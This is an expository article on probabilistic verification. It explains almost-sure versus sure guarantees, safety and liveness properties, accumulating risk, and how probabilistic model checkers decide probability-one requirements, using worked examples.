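# Safety guarantees that hold with probability one but not on every run

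## What it means for a guarantee to hold surely, almost surely or nearly

Many systems behave partly at random. A network drops a packet, a sensor misreads a distance, or a program tosses a coin by design. A run of such a system is the sequence of states, finite or infinite, that it passes through in one complete execution. To prove anything about the system, an engineer needs a specification, which divides the possible runs into acceptable ones and failures, and a probability model, which assigns probabilities to runs. A guarantee combines the two and comes in several strengths. The strongest guarantee is that every run the probability model allows is acceptable. A slightly weaker one is that the outcome is acceptable with probability one. The two are equivalent for many systems, but in others some runs fail even though the probability of failure is zero.

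The standard illustration is a sender who repeats a message over an unreliable channel until it gets through. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1, regardless of earlier attempts, so the chance of ten losses in a row is one in ten billion. Doyen and Guha (2026) give the general version in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*: if each attempt fails with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $p^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. The message therefore arrives with probability one, but the probability model still allows a run in which every attempt fails. Delivery is *almost sure* (true with probability one) but not *sure* (true of every run the model allows). The failing run forms a set of *measure zero*, which means that the set has total probability zero, even though it is not empty.

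*Probabilistic Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides by Pranger (2022), presents nearly the same channel to students as a puzzle. Classical model checking, the automated search of a system's states for violations, asks whether a property holds on all paths or on some path. For this channel, it would find that not every path delivers the message and that some path never does. Pranger says such questions make no sense once probabilities are involved. That is a little strong, since both questions have correct answers, but the answers would be the same for a channel that lost 99% of its messages.

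### Probabilities of infinite runs

The all-failures run is infinitely long, so saying that it has probability zero takes some care. The probability of a finite sequence of steps is the product of the steps' probabilities. Katoen points out in *Model Checking Meets Probability* that this product is typically zero for an infinite run, so one cannot build a useful theory by adding up the probabilities of single runs.

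The way round this is to give probabilities to sets of runs that share a finite beginning. Write $P(s,t)$ for the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $t$. The set of all infinite runs that begin with $s_0 s_1 \dots s_n$ is a *cylinder set*, and its probability is

$$P(s_0,s_1)\cdot P(s_1,s_2)\cdots P(s_{n-1},s_n).$$

These numbers determine the probability of every set built from cylinder sets by complements and countable unions. "The message eventually arrives" is such a set because it is the union of "arrives at the first attempt", "arrives at the second", and so on. For every $n$, the run in which every attempt fails lies inside the cylinder set of $n$ losses, so its probability is at most $0.1^n$. Its probability is therefore zero.

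Katoen's own example is a method, due to Knuth and Yao, for imitating a six-sided die with a fair coin. Three tosses can lead to the outcome 4, which has probability 1/8. But some tosses lead back to an earlier state, and each trip round that loop has probability 1/4. The total probability of getting a 4 is therefore

$$\tfrac18\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots\right)=\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac43=\tfrac16,$$

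as it should be. The other five numbers also come out at 1/6. Together the six use up all the probability, which leaves nothing for the runs that go round a loop forever. Those runs exist all the same, so the imitation die almost surely shows a number, and does not surely show one. (A single infinite run can have positive probability if chance stops playing a part in it. The run that reaches 4 in three tosses and then stays there has probability 1/8.)

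### Markov chains, decision processes and policies

Both examples are *Markov chains*, probability models in which the next state depends at random on the current state alone. A Markov chain is specified by its set of states, its starting state and a table of transition probabilities in which each row adds up to one. Pranger's channel has four states. The sender moves from the start to an attempt, which leads to "lost" with probability 1/10 and to "delivered" with probability 9/10. "Lost" leads back to another attempt, and "delivered" leads back to the start for the next message. The states don't record earlier losses, so the hundredth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

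The survey chapter *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, uses the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. In the first version the robot drifts, and from its starting cell it stays put with probability 0.2, moves east with probability 0.35, south with 0.4 and south-east with 0.05. This is another Markov chain. In the second version the robot picks a direction, but obstacles sometimes push it into a cell it wasn't aiming for. This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a Markov chain in which an agent's choice of action affects the probabilities of the next state.

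The probability of a run in an MDP depends on how the agent chooses its actions. The rule it uses is called a *policy*, or a strategy in the literature on games. A policy may choose at random, and it may take the whole history into account. Suppose the robot has to reach a certain goal within three steps. The best policy does so with probability 0.99, and in one cell its choice depends on the time. If the robot arrives there after one step, it should go east, which reaches the goal with probability 0.9. If it arrives after two steps, it should go west, because the eastern route would now take too long. Once the policy is fixed, the probability of any finite beginning of a run is again a product, but each step now contributes two factors, the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state.

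### Five grades of guarantee

Let $\Phi$ be the set of acceptable runs and $\Pr^\sigma(\Phi)$ the probability of an acceptable run under policy $\sigma$. For the last grade, let $C$ be a quantity measured on each run, such as the number of visits to a dangerous state, and let $E^\sigma[C]$ be its average under $\sigma$.

| Grade | What has to be true | A case that reaches this grade and no higher |
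|---|---|---|
| Sure | Some policy $\sigma$ allows only runs in $\Phi$ | The sender makes at least one attempt |
| Almost sure | Some $\sigma$ has $\Pr^\sigma(\Phi)=1$ | The sender repeats without limit until delivery |
| Limit-sure | For every $\lambda>0$, some $\sigma$ has $\Pr^\sigma(\Phi)\ge 1-\lambda$ | Two robots at a guarded door (below) |
| Probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ | For one stated $\varepsilon$, some $\sigma$ has $\Pr^\sigma(\Phi)\ge 1-\varepsilon$ | The sender gives up after three attempts |
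| Bound on an expected value | Some $\sigma$ has $E^\sigma[C]\le d$ for a stated $d$ | The robot enters the hazard once on every run |

Among the first four grades, each implies those below it. The bound on an expected value is outside this ordering because it constrains an average rather than the share of acceptable runs. In games with an opponent, the policy has to reach its grade whatever the opponent does.

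Limit-sure, the least familiar of these, means that for every positive error, however small, some policy succeeds with probability at least one minus that error, though no single policy need reach one. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots are trying to get through a door. In each round, each robot either crosses or hides, while a guard scans one of them. If both cross, they collide and break, and the game ends in failure. If just one crosses and the guard is scanning the other, the team wins. Otherwise, they try again.

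With a shared coin the robots could agree on who goes. Each round would then succeed with probability one half, whichever robot the guard scanned, and the team would win almost surely. Without a shared coin, let each robot cross with probability $\epsilon$ on its own private randomness. In any round the team wins with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ and breaks with probability $\epsilon^2$. The overall chance of winning is

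$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon^2}=1-\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ the team gets through 99% of the time, and with $\epsilon=0.0001$, 99.99% of the time. The game lasts $1/\epsilon$ rounds on average, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means a longer wait. No policy reaches probability one, because if there is never a round in which both robots might cross, the guard can always scan the only one that might, and the team waits forever. If there is such a round, the robots might collide in it.

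This gap depends on unlimited precision. If the robots' random number generators cannot produce a positive probability below one in a thousand, the team cannot do better than 99.9%. In *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games*, Chatterjee (2011) proved a general result of this kind for two-player games with simultaneous moves. When the precision of a player's probabilities has a fixed bound, the player can win limit-surely in exactly the situations where the player can win almost surely.

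The gap is also absent in simpler settings. A plain Markov chain has no policy to vary, so the probability is a single number, and if it is at least $1-\lambda$ for every positive $\lambda$, it must be one. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2013) records that the two grades also coincide for one agent trying to reach a target in a finite MDP. A second requirement can bring the gap back. In an example from *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Piterman, 2018), a player may repeat a gamble that wins half the time, but must also make sure that every run stops. The player can try up to $N$ times and then quit, which wins with probability $1-1/2^N$. Any policy that surely stops must quit at some point if the player keeps losing, and it reaches that point with positive probability, so it cannot win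 with probability one.

A guarantee that holds with at least a stated probability is weaker still. For example, a sender that gives up after three attempts and delivers with probability 0.999 meets a requirement of 99% but not one of 99.99%. If the sender is limited to three attempts, no policy can do better than 0.999.

A guarantee about a probability and a guarantee about an expected value are different, and either can hold while the other fails. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list two sample requirements for their robot: that it avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.9, and that its expected number of hazard visits in the first $k$ steps be at most 4.5. A robot that enters the hazard exactly once on every run meets the second requirement but avoids the hazard with probability 0. A robot that avoids the hazard on 95% of runs and spends 200 steps in it on the other 5% meets the first requirement,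 but its expected number of visits is 10. The chance of at least one visit never exceeds the expected number of visits, so a bound on the expected number also limits that chance if the bound is below 1, but a bound of 4.5 does not.

### When sure and almost sure coincide

If the sender is limited to three attempts, sure and almost sure guarantees no longer differ. There are only four possible runs: delivery at the first, second or third attempt, and failure. Failure has probability 0.001, so delivery is neither sure nor almost sure. The two grades are equivalent whenever there are finitely many outcomes and each has positive probability, because even one failing outcome makes the probability of failure positive. They would also be equivalent with a limit of a million attempts, although the chance of failure would then be too small to observe.

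Holding surely and holding almost surely can differ only if the probability model has nonempty sets of probability zero. Infinite runs allow such sets, as do continuous quantities such as an exact position. Even then, the two grades are equivalent for some properties. For example, if a finite Markov chain avoids a bad state with probability one, it avoids that state on every run.

### How risks accumulate

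The sender succeeds almost surely because it gets endless chances to succeed. A system with endless chances to fail is in the opposite position. Suppose that on occasion $k$ it fails with probability $p_k$, independently of the other occasions, and that each $p_k$ is below one. It survives the first $n$ occasions with probability

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n),$$

and the chance that it never fails is the limit of this product. The limit is positive exactly when the sum $p_1+p_2+\dots$ is finite.

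One half of the rule follows from the inequality $1-x\le e^{-x}$, which makes the product at most $e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_n)}$. This goes to zero if the sum grows without bound. For the other half, suppose the sum is finite. Then the risks after some occasion $N$ add up to at most $1/2$. The chance of failing at least once after $N$ is no more than that sum, so the system gets through all the later occasions with probability at least $1/2$. It also gets through the first $N$ with positive probability, since that probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The occasions are independent, so the probability of getting through all of them is the product of these two probabilities, which is positive.

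A constant risk, however small, has an infinite sum and so ends in failure almost surely. At a risk of one in a thousand per occasion, a system survives 1,000 occasions with probability 37% and 10,000 occasions with probability about 0.005%. (The run that never fails still exists, just as the sender's all-failures run does.) A falling risk can also lead to failure almost surely. If $p_k=1/(k+1)$, the chance of surviving $n$ occasions is exactly $1/(n+1)$, which tends to 0. If $p_k=1/(k+1)^2$, that chance tends to 1/2, so the system has an even chance of lasting forever. The forum post *You must on average be improving to not guarantee failure* uses a similar argument to show that risks which shrink geometrically or like $1/n^2$ leave a positive chance of never failing.

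Independence is a strong assumption for a real system, where one mistake may well make the next more likely. The product formula still holds without independence if $p_k$ is the chance of failing on occasion $k$ *given* no failure so far. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which concerns AI agents that overlook safety constraints during long tasks, uses this conditional form. If the risk stays at or above some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ after every safe history, the chance of a violation within $n$ occasions is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches one exponentially. Here $n$ counts the agent's opportunities to do something unsafe, so a long conversation with few such opportunities adds little risk.

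The constant-risk case also roughly models ordinary task failure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent faces a fixed chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by a certain amount, as with radioactive decay, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. By the same formula, an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. That figure assumes the risk stays constant, so an agent that caught and repaired its own mistakes could do better on long tasks than the model predicts.

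## Which properties can hold with probability one and still fail on some run

The repeating sender delivers its message with probability one but can still fail on some run, whereas a finite Markov chain that avoids a bad state with probability one avoids it on every run. A visit to a bad state happens at a definite step and can't be undone later, but no single step establishes that the message will never be delivered, because the next attempt might succeed.

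### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

A requirement divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A run that stops counts as staying in its last state forever, so all runs are infinite. A *bad prefix* is a finite sequence of states that has no acceptable continuation. A requirement is a *safety property* if every unacceptable run begins with a bad prefix, as with "the robot never enters the room". It is a *liveness property* if there are no bad prefixes, as with "the program eventually stops".

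Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness in 1977. Informally, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually does. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) recounts how Alpern and Schneider later defined both exactly and proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The requirement that a robot stay in the corridor until it reaches the dock combines a safety property (the robot doesn't leave the corridor before reaching the dock) with a liveness property (the robot eventually reaches the dock). The robot can violate the requirement by leaving the corridor too early, which produces a bad prefix, or by wandering up and down the corridor forever, which doesn't. Any requirement can be split in a similar way. The safety part holds on every run that has no bad prefix. The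 liveness part holds on every run that satisfies the requirement and every run that has a bad prefix. This second part is a liveness property because any finite sequence can be continued so that it holds. If the sequence is already bad, every continuation works, and if it isn't, at least one continuation satisfies the requirement.

### Why almost sure safety is sure safety in discrete models

Suppose a Markov chain has finitely or countably many states, and some possible run violates a safety property, where "possible" means that every step of the run has positive probability. By definition, the run has a bad prefix, and every run that begins with this prefix violates the property. The probability of a violation is therefore at least the probability of the prefix, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. This product is positive because the prefix has finitely many steps, each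 with positive probability. So if a safety property holds with probability one, no possible run violates it.

The proof depends on the prefix being finite. The sender's all-failures run has probability zero because the corresponding product has infinitely many factors of 0.1. The proof also requires a probability of exactly one, not just a value too close to one for any test to tell the difference.

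The same proof works for an agent with a policy, since each step then contributes two positive factors instead of one. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for a team that faces an opponent, and shows that the team does not need randomness. At each state, the team can always play the same joint action, chosen from those that its random policy plays with positive probability. If an opponent's reply could then lead to a state from which the team can no longer guarantee safety, the original policy would also have had a positive chance of reaching that state, so it would not have been safe with probability one.

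### Safety with a probability as close to one as desired

In a game with finitely many states, players and actions, a team can stay safe limit-surely exactly when it can do so almost surely, and therefore exactly when it can do so surely. Researchers already knew this for two-player games, and Brice and colleagues proved it for teams whose members randomise privately. For aims other than safety, a limit-sure guarantee can be weaker than an almost-sure one, because no single policy has to reach probability one. The two robots at the guarded door, an example from the same paper, could get through limit-surely but not almost surely.

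In the door example, whether hiding forever works depends on the robots' aim. If each robot crosses with probability $\epsilon$ in every round, they eventually collide with probability $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, these policies approach the policy of hiding forever, which is safe on every run and therefore works if the robots only want to avoid breaking. If they want to get through the door, the original policies succeed with probability $1-\epsilon$, but hiding forever never gets either robot through.

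The proof generalises the first half of this example. For each whole number $m\ge 2$, let $K_m$ be the set of team policies that stay safe with probability at least $1-1/m$ against every opponent. If the team can win limit-surely, none of these sets is empty, and each contains the next. The proof then needs two facts:

- Each $K_m$ is closed, meaning that if policies in $K_m$ approach some limit, the limit is in $K_m$ too. The chance of staying safe for $n$ steps depends continuously on finitely many action probabilities, so in the limit it is still at least $1-1/m$. This is true for every $n$, and hence for staying safe forever.
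- The space of policies is compact. Because each player has finitely many actions, any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that approaches some policy.

If we pick one policy from each $K_m$, some subsequence converges to a limit that belongs to every $K_m$. This limit policy is safe with probability at least $1-1/m$ for every $m$, so it is safe with probability one. The argument fails for reaching a goal because the corresponding sets need not be closed. Robots that cross with probability $\epsilon$ in each round need about $1/\epsilon$ rounds, so no fixed number of steps makes success likely under every policy.

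A cruder argument gives a lower bound on the probability of a violation when the team cannot guarantee safety from its current state. Let $\eta$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the game, $k$ the number of actions the opponent has and $N$ the number of states. If the opponent picks actions uniformly at random, then at each step the game has a chance of at least $\eta/k$ of moving a stage closer to a violation, whatever the team does. A violation is at most $N$ stages away, so its probability is at least $(\eta/k)^N$. For a game with five states, two opponent actions and a smallest positive transition probability of 0.1, this bound is about three in ten million.

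Does the theorem survive if there are infinitely many actions? The limit-sure part does not. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017), in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, describe a process in which an agent repeatedly chooses a whole number $i$ and then fails with probability $2^{-i}$. One can picture an operator who checks each command $i$ times before sending it, where every check halves the risk. Suppose the operator makes $n+1$ checks on the first command, $n+2$ on the second, and so on. The chance of ever failing is then at most

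$$2^{-(n+1)}+2^{-(n+2)}+\dots=2^{-n},$$

which is as small as the operator likes. But no policy is safe with probability one, because even the first command carries some risk. A fixed routine is far worse. With finite memory, the risk per command never falls below some positive level, and a risk like that ends in failure almost surely.

The set of policies is not compact here, since the policies "make one check", "make two checks" and so on do not approach any policy. Sure and almost sure safety are still equivalent, because a bad prefix still has positive probability. Having infinitely many states does not by itself rule out a best policy. As Kiefer and colleagues note, if a single agent has finitely many choices in each state, it can always pick the one with the best chance of lasting safety. With infinitely many choices, there may be no best one.

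### Why liveness properties are different

For the sender, a finite string of losses has positive probability, but it is not a bad prefix, because almost all runs that begin with it eventually succeed. The sender fails only on the run where every attempt is lost, and every finite prefix of that run is also a prefix of runs that succeed.

Faran and Kupferman (2016) proved in *Spanning the Spectrum from Safety to Liveness* that, for infinite sequences of random symbols, a property that holds with probability one has no bad prefix, which makes it a liveness property. The converse is false. For example, the requirement that every toss of a fair coin come up heads from some point on is a liveness property, because any finite sequence of tosses could continue with heads forever, but it holds with probability zero.

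When a requirement combines safety and liveness, only the liveness part can hold with probability one and still fail on some run. Suppose the robot in a discrete model has probability one of staying in the corridor until it reaches the dock. Then it doesn't leave too early on any possible run, but there may still be runs on which it never arrives.

Faran and Kupferman also measure how close a property comes to being a safety property. Their *safety level* is the probability that a run has a bad prefix, given that the run is unacceptable. They compute it for random sequences in which every symbol is equally likely at every step. Safety properties have level 1 and liveness properties level 0. (If a property has probability one, the definition would divide by zero, and they set the level to 0.)

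Suppose the requirement is that the first toss of a fair coin is heads and that from some point on every toss is heads. Almost every run violates it, since tails almost surely comes up infinitely often. Half of the runs start with tails, which is a bad prefix, and the other half have no bad prefix, so the safety level is 1/2. The corridor requirement has level 1, although it isn't a safety property. If "in the corridor" and "at the dock" are decided by independent fair coin tosses at each step, the robot fails with probability 1/3. The only failure without a bad prefix is the run on which the robot stays in the corridor forever and never reaches the dock, and that run has probability zero.

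Faran and Kupferman suggest that an algorithm designed for safety properties is more likely to work on a property with a high level. But the level may mislead, because a real system seldom behaves like a sequence of fair coin tosses. If the coin came up heads 90% of the time, only a tenth of the failures in the first example would have a bad prefix.

### Exact values of continuous quantities

The proof for discrete states does not work when a possible step can have probability zero. For example, suppose a program draws a number uniformly from the interval $[0,1]$ and fails if the number is exactly 0.5. Never failing is a safety property because a violation can be seen after one step. For small positive $\delta$, the draw lands within $\delta$ of 0.5 with probability $2\delta$. The probability of drawing exactly 0.5 is at most $2\delta$ for every such $\delta$, so it is zero. But 0.5 is still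 a possible draw, so the program is almost surely safe but not surely safe. The same argument shows that every number in the interval has probability zero, even though each draw produces one of them.

Now suppose the program fails whenever the draw lands in an interval of width one millionth around 0.5, so each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. If independent draws go on forever, a failure occurs with probability one. The same holds for any constant positive risk, so a narrower interval would only delay the failure.

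Which values are possible is less obvious here than in a discrete model. Removing 0.5 from the interval would not change the probability that a uniform draw gives to any range of numbers, so the probabilities do not determine whether 0.5 is possible. A common convention counts a value as possible if every interval around it, however short, has positive probability. Under that convention, sure and almost sure safety coincide again for a single draw, provided that each forbidden value lies inside an interval of forbidden values. If a forbidden value is possible, the forbidden interval around it then has positive probability.

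On a computer, a typical random number generator picks from $2^{53}$ equally spaced numbers, one of which is 0.5. The program therefore fails with probability about $10^{-16}$ on each draw, so it is not even almost surely safe.

### Requirements about the probability itself

Some requirements concern a probability rather than a run, for example that the probability of a crash be at most 0.5, so no single run can violate them. In *Probably Safe or Live*, Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014) extended the definitions of safety and liveness to such requirements by replacing the run with a tree. The tree contains everything that a Markov chain might do, with the probability of each branch, and a finite beginning is the tree cut off at some depth. They proved that a requirement is a safety property exactly when every violation has a finite counterexample, meaning a cut-off tree that no continuation can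 make satisfy the requirement. It is a liveness property exactly when no violation has such a counterexample.

"The crash probability is at most 0.5" is a safety property in this sense. If the true probability is higher, some finite set of finite paths to a crash has a total probability above 0.5, and listing those paths refutes the requirement. "The crash probability is *below* 0.5" is neither a safety nor a liveness property. Suppose a chain crashes with probability 0.4 at each step, shuts down safely with probability 0.4 and otherwise carries on. It crashes within one step with probability 0.4, within two with 0.48 and within three with 0.496. The total is exactly 0.5, which violates the requirement, but at any finite depth the remaining branch could still turn out never to crash, which would keep the total below 0.5. "The system eventually recovers with probability at least 0.5" is a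 liveness property, because any tree cut off at a finite depth could be continued so that every branch recovers.

The results of Katoen and colleagues agree with those for single runs. In a Markov chain, "always $a$" holds with probability one exactly when it holds on every path, but "eventually $a$" can hold with probability one and still fail on some path.

### Four requirements to classify

The wording of a requirement can be misleading about its type. The reader may like to classify these four before going on, assuming a discrete probability model:

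- An agent never deletes the database.
- A service always eventually answers.
- A program stops within 100 steps.
- A system's long-run error rate is below 1%.

"Never deletes the database" is a safety property, because any run that violates it contains a first deletion. If the agent deletes the database on even one possible run, it does so with positive probability. "Restores the database after every deletion" is a liveness property if there is no deadline, since the restoration could always come later. Adding a one-hour deadline makes it a safety property.

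"Always eventually answers" is a liveness property, despite the word "always", because after any finite history the service could still answer every outstanding request. No finite history can confirm the requirement either, since the service might ignore the next request. Suppose that at each step the service answers a waiting request with probability 0.9. The probability that it leaves a given request unanswered forever is zero. Since there are only countably many requests, the probability that it leaves any of them unanswered forever is also zero. The service therefore almost surely answers them all, although some possible runs still leave a request unanswered forever. Adding a deadline of ten steps turns the requirement into a safety property. The service misses each deadline with probability $10^{-10}$, so if independent requests keep coming forever, it almost surely misses at least one,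 and the probability of meeting the requirement falls from one to zero.

"Eventually stops" is a liveness property, but "stops within 100 steps" is a safety property because any run still going after step 100 has a bad prefix. A program that tosses a fair coin once per step until it gets heads stops almost surely, but it needs more than 100 tosses with probability $2^{-100}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$. It therefore does not satisfy the 100-step bound, even almost surely.

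"Long-run error rate below 1%" is a liveness property if the rate means the limit of the fraction of wrong answers as the number of answers grows. A million errors or a million correct answers at the start don't change that limit. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) proves a general result, with average response time as an example: if a property doesn't depend on any finite beginning of a run, no finite beginning can refute or confirm it. If a system gets each answer wrong with probability 0.5%, independently of the others, its long-run error rate is almost surely 0.5% by the law of large numbers, but a run on which every answer is wrong is still possible. A requirement that at most one of the first 100 answers be wrong is a safety property, and this system violates it with probability about 9%.

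## How model checkers decide probability-one properties, and specifications that demand certainty as well

The repeating sender has so few states that one can work out by hand whether it delivers almost surely. A real protocol may have millions, so engineers use a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a probability model and a requirement and computes whether the requirement holds with the necessary probability. Ordinary model checking ignores probabilities. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give two typical requirements for it, that no two threads of a program obtain a lock at the same time and that a system always eventually acknowledges a request. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* gives one that needs probabilities, that a message arrive within 5 milliseconds with probability at least 0.89. Engineers mostly run probabilistic model checkers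 before deployment, though some runtime monitors repeat the computation while an AI agent is working.

### The logic PCTL

A model checker needs its requirements in a formal language. One of the most popular is *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which Katoen and colleagues used for their work on safety and liveness. It has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a run. The link between them is the probability operator. The state formula

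$$[\varphi]_{\ge q}$$

is true in state $s$ if the runs that start in $s$ and satisfy the path formula $\varphi$ have total probability at least $q$. The comparison can also be $>$, $\le$ or $<$.

The basic path formulas are $\mathsf{X}\,a$ ("$a$ holds in the next state"), $a\,\mathsf{U}\,b$ ("$b$ holds at some point, and $a$ holds until then") and $a\,\mathsf{W}\,b$, which is the same except that $b$ need never happen if $a$ holds forever. The abbreviations used most in practice are $\Diamond a$ for "eventually $a$" and $\Box a$ for "always $a$". So $[\Diamond\,\text{delivered}]_{\ge 1}$ requires almost sure delivery, and $[\Box\,\neg\text{crash}]_{\ge 0.999}$ requires that, with probability at least 0.999, the system never crashes.

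Formulas can also be nested. For example, $[\Diamond\,[\Box\,\neg\text{crash}]_{\ge 1}]_{\ge 0.999}$ means that with probability at least 0.999 the system reaches a state from which it almost surely never crashes. A model checker first marks every state that satisfies the inner formula, then treats the marked states as the goal of the outer one.

With the bound $\ge 1$, the probability operator requires a property to hold almost surely, but not on every run. The repeating sender therefore satisfies $[\Diamond\,\text{delivered}]_{\ge 1}$ even though it has a run on which nothing arrives.

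### Finding the states that reach a goal with probability one

Suppose the sender runs on a battery and has five states:

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Sending | Delivered (0.9), waiting (0.1) |
| Waiting | Sending (1) |
| Low battery | Sending (0.5), flat (0.5) |
| Flat | Flat (1) |
| Delivered | Delivered (1) |

From which states does the sender deliver with probability one? The algorithm makes two backward searches through the transitions.

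1. Start from the goal, "delivered", and go backwards, marking every state that has some path to it. "Sending" leads to "delivered", and both "waiting" and "low battery" lead to "sending". Only "flat" remains unmarked, so from there the probability of delivery is 0.
2. Start from the unmarked states and go backwards again, this time without passing through the goal. "Low battery" can lead to "flat", and nothing leads to "low battery". These two states therefore have a probability of delivery below one.
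3. The remaining states, "sending", "waiting" and "delivered", reach the goal with probability one.

The second search correctly rejects "low battery", because a finite path to a hopeless state has positive probability. Less obviously, every remaining state reaches the goal with probability one. A run from such a state can't enter a hopeless state before it reaches the goal, so until then some path to the goal always remains. If the chain has $n$ states, the shortest such path takes at most $n-1$ steps. Let $c$ be the smallest probability among these shortest paths, which is positive because there are finitely many states. In each block of $n-1$ steps, the run has a chance of at least $c$ of reaching the goal, so it misses the goal for $k$ blocks in a row with probability at most $(1-c)^k$, which goes to zero. In the example, a message in either "sending" or "waiting" is delivered within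 two steps with probability 0.9, so the chance that it is still undelivered after $2k$ steps is at most $0.1^k$.

Both searches use only the list of possible transitions and do no arithmetic, so the answer would be the same if each attempt succeeded with probability 0.001 instead of 0.9.

This depends on the chain being finite, since otherwise there may be no smallest positive $c$. For example, suppose a walker on the whole numbers starts at 1 and moves up or down by one at each step. If the two directions are equally likely, the walker reaches 0 with probability one. If the walker goes down with probability 0.4 and up with probability 0.6, the probability of reaching 0 is only 2/3, even though the same transitions are possible.

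### Missing transitions and thresholds

Now suppose that waiting can drain the battery, so that "waiting" leads to "low battery" with probability $\delta$ and to "sending" with probability $1-\delta$. The second search then goes from "flat" to "low battery", "waiting" and "sending", in that order. For every positive $\delta$, only "delivered" itself still has probability one.

A threshold such as 0.999 is a different kind of question, because the model checker has to compute the probability. Write $x_S$, $x_W$ and $x_L$ for the chance of delivery from "sending", "waiting" and "low battery". Each is an average over what can happen next:

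$$x_S=0.9+0.1\,x_W,\qquad x_W=(1-\delta)\,x_S+\delta\,x_L,\qquad x_L=0.5\,x_S.$$

The solution is $x_S=18/(18+\delta)$. If $\delta$ is 1%, the sender delivers with probability 0.99944 and meets the threshold. If $\delta$ is 2%, the probability is 0.99889, which is below the threshold. So an engineer needs a decent estimate of $\delta$ to check the threshold, but only needs to know whether $\delta$ is zero to answer the probability-one question.

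Errors in the estimated probabilities don't affect the probability-one answer, but a single forgotten transition can reverse it. An engineer who overlooked the draining battery would conclude that delivery was almost sure, when the true probability might be 0.9989. If $\delta$ is one in a billion, the sender fails with probability of about $6\times10^{-11}$. A calculation rounded to nine decimal places would then give exactly 1 for delivery, while the graph search would correctly show that delivery isn't almost sure.

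### Every policy or some policy

In an MDP the probability also depends on the policy, so "reaches the goal with probability one" could mean under every policy or under at least one. An engineer designing the controller wants to know whether some policy works. If something outside the engineer's control makes the choices, such as a scheduler or a user, the requirement should hold for every policy.

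Suppose the sender with a low battery now has a choice. It can send at once, which delivers the message with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the battery flat, or it can recharge first, which always takes it back to "sending". Waiting still drains the battery 1% of the time.

To find the states from which *some* policy succeeds with probability one, the model checker starts with all the states as candidates and prunes:

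1. Forbid every action that might lead to a state that is no longer a candidate.
2. Remove every state that can't reach the goal using the actions that remain.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

The first round removes "flat". The second forbids sending at once on a low battery, because that might lead to "flat", but keeps "low battery" because the sender can recharge. Every state except "flat" remains, and the policy of always recharging delivers with probability one from each of them.

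To check that every policy reaches the goal with probability one, the model checker finds the states where some policy can avoid the goal forever, then searches backwards from them, using any action. In this example, the search starts at "flat" and goes back through "low battery", "waiting" and "sending", so only "delivered" passes. "Sending" fails even though the worst policy delivers from it with probability 0.9994. If the sender could also stay in "waiting" indefinitely, some policy would never deliver from there, although nothing would break. Requirements that something eventually happen under every policy often fail for this reason, unless the engineer adds an assumption ruling out endless stalling.

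### One goal surely and another almost surely

A designer may want a different grade of guarantee for each of two goals. Chatterjee and Piterman describe a case where the system must never violate one critical condition, while a probabilistic guarantee is enough for the other. The same policy has to achieve both.

This research usually states goals as *parity conditions*. Each state gets a whole number, its priority, and a run is acceptable if the highest priority it visits infinitely often is even. With suitable priorities, a parity condition can require a system to do something infinitely often, to eventually stop doing it, or to meet a combination of such requirements.

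Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, give a small MDP that one can picture as a server which has to keep making backups. An automatic backup works half the time. The server can also call an engineer, who always succeeds. The first goal is that the server complete infinitely many backups, and it must hold surely. The second is that the server call the engineer only finitely many times, and it must hold almost surely. (For the first goal, a completed backup has priority 2 and everything else has priority 1. For the second, a visit from the engineer has priority 1 and everything else has priority 0.)

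No policy can achieve both goals surely, because on the run where every automatic attempt fails, all the backups have to come from the engineer. A policy that never calls the engineer achieves both almost surely, but on that run it makes no backups, which violates the first goal.

Berthon and colleagues solve this with ever longer rounds. In a simple version of their policy, the server makes up to $i$ automatic attempts in round $i$ and calls the engineer only if they all fail. After a backup of either kind, the next round begins. Every round is finite and ends with a backup, so the first goal holds on every run. The server calls the engineer in round $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$, so the expected number of calls over the whole infinite run is

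$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1.$$

If the server had a positive probability of making infinitely many calls, the expected number of calls would be infinite. So it almost surely makes only finitely many.

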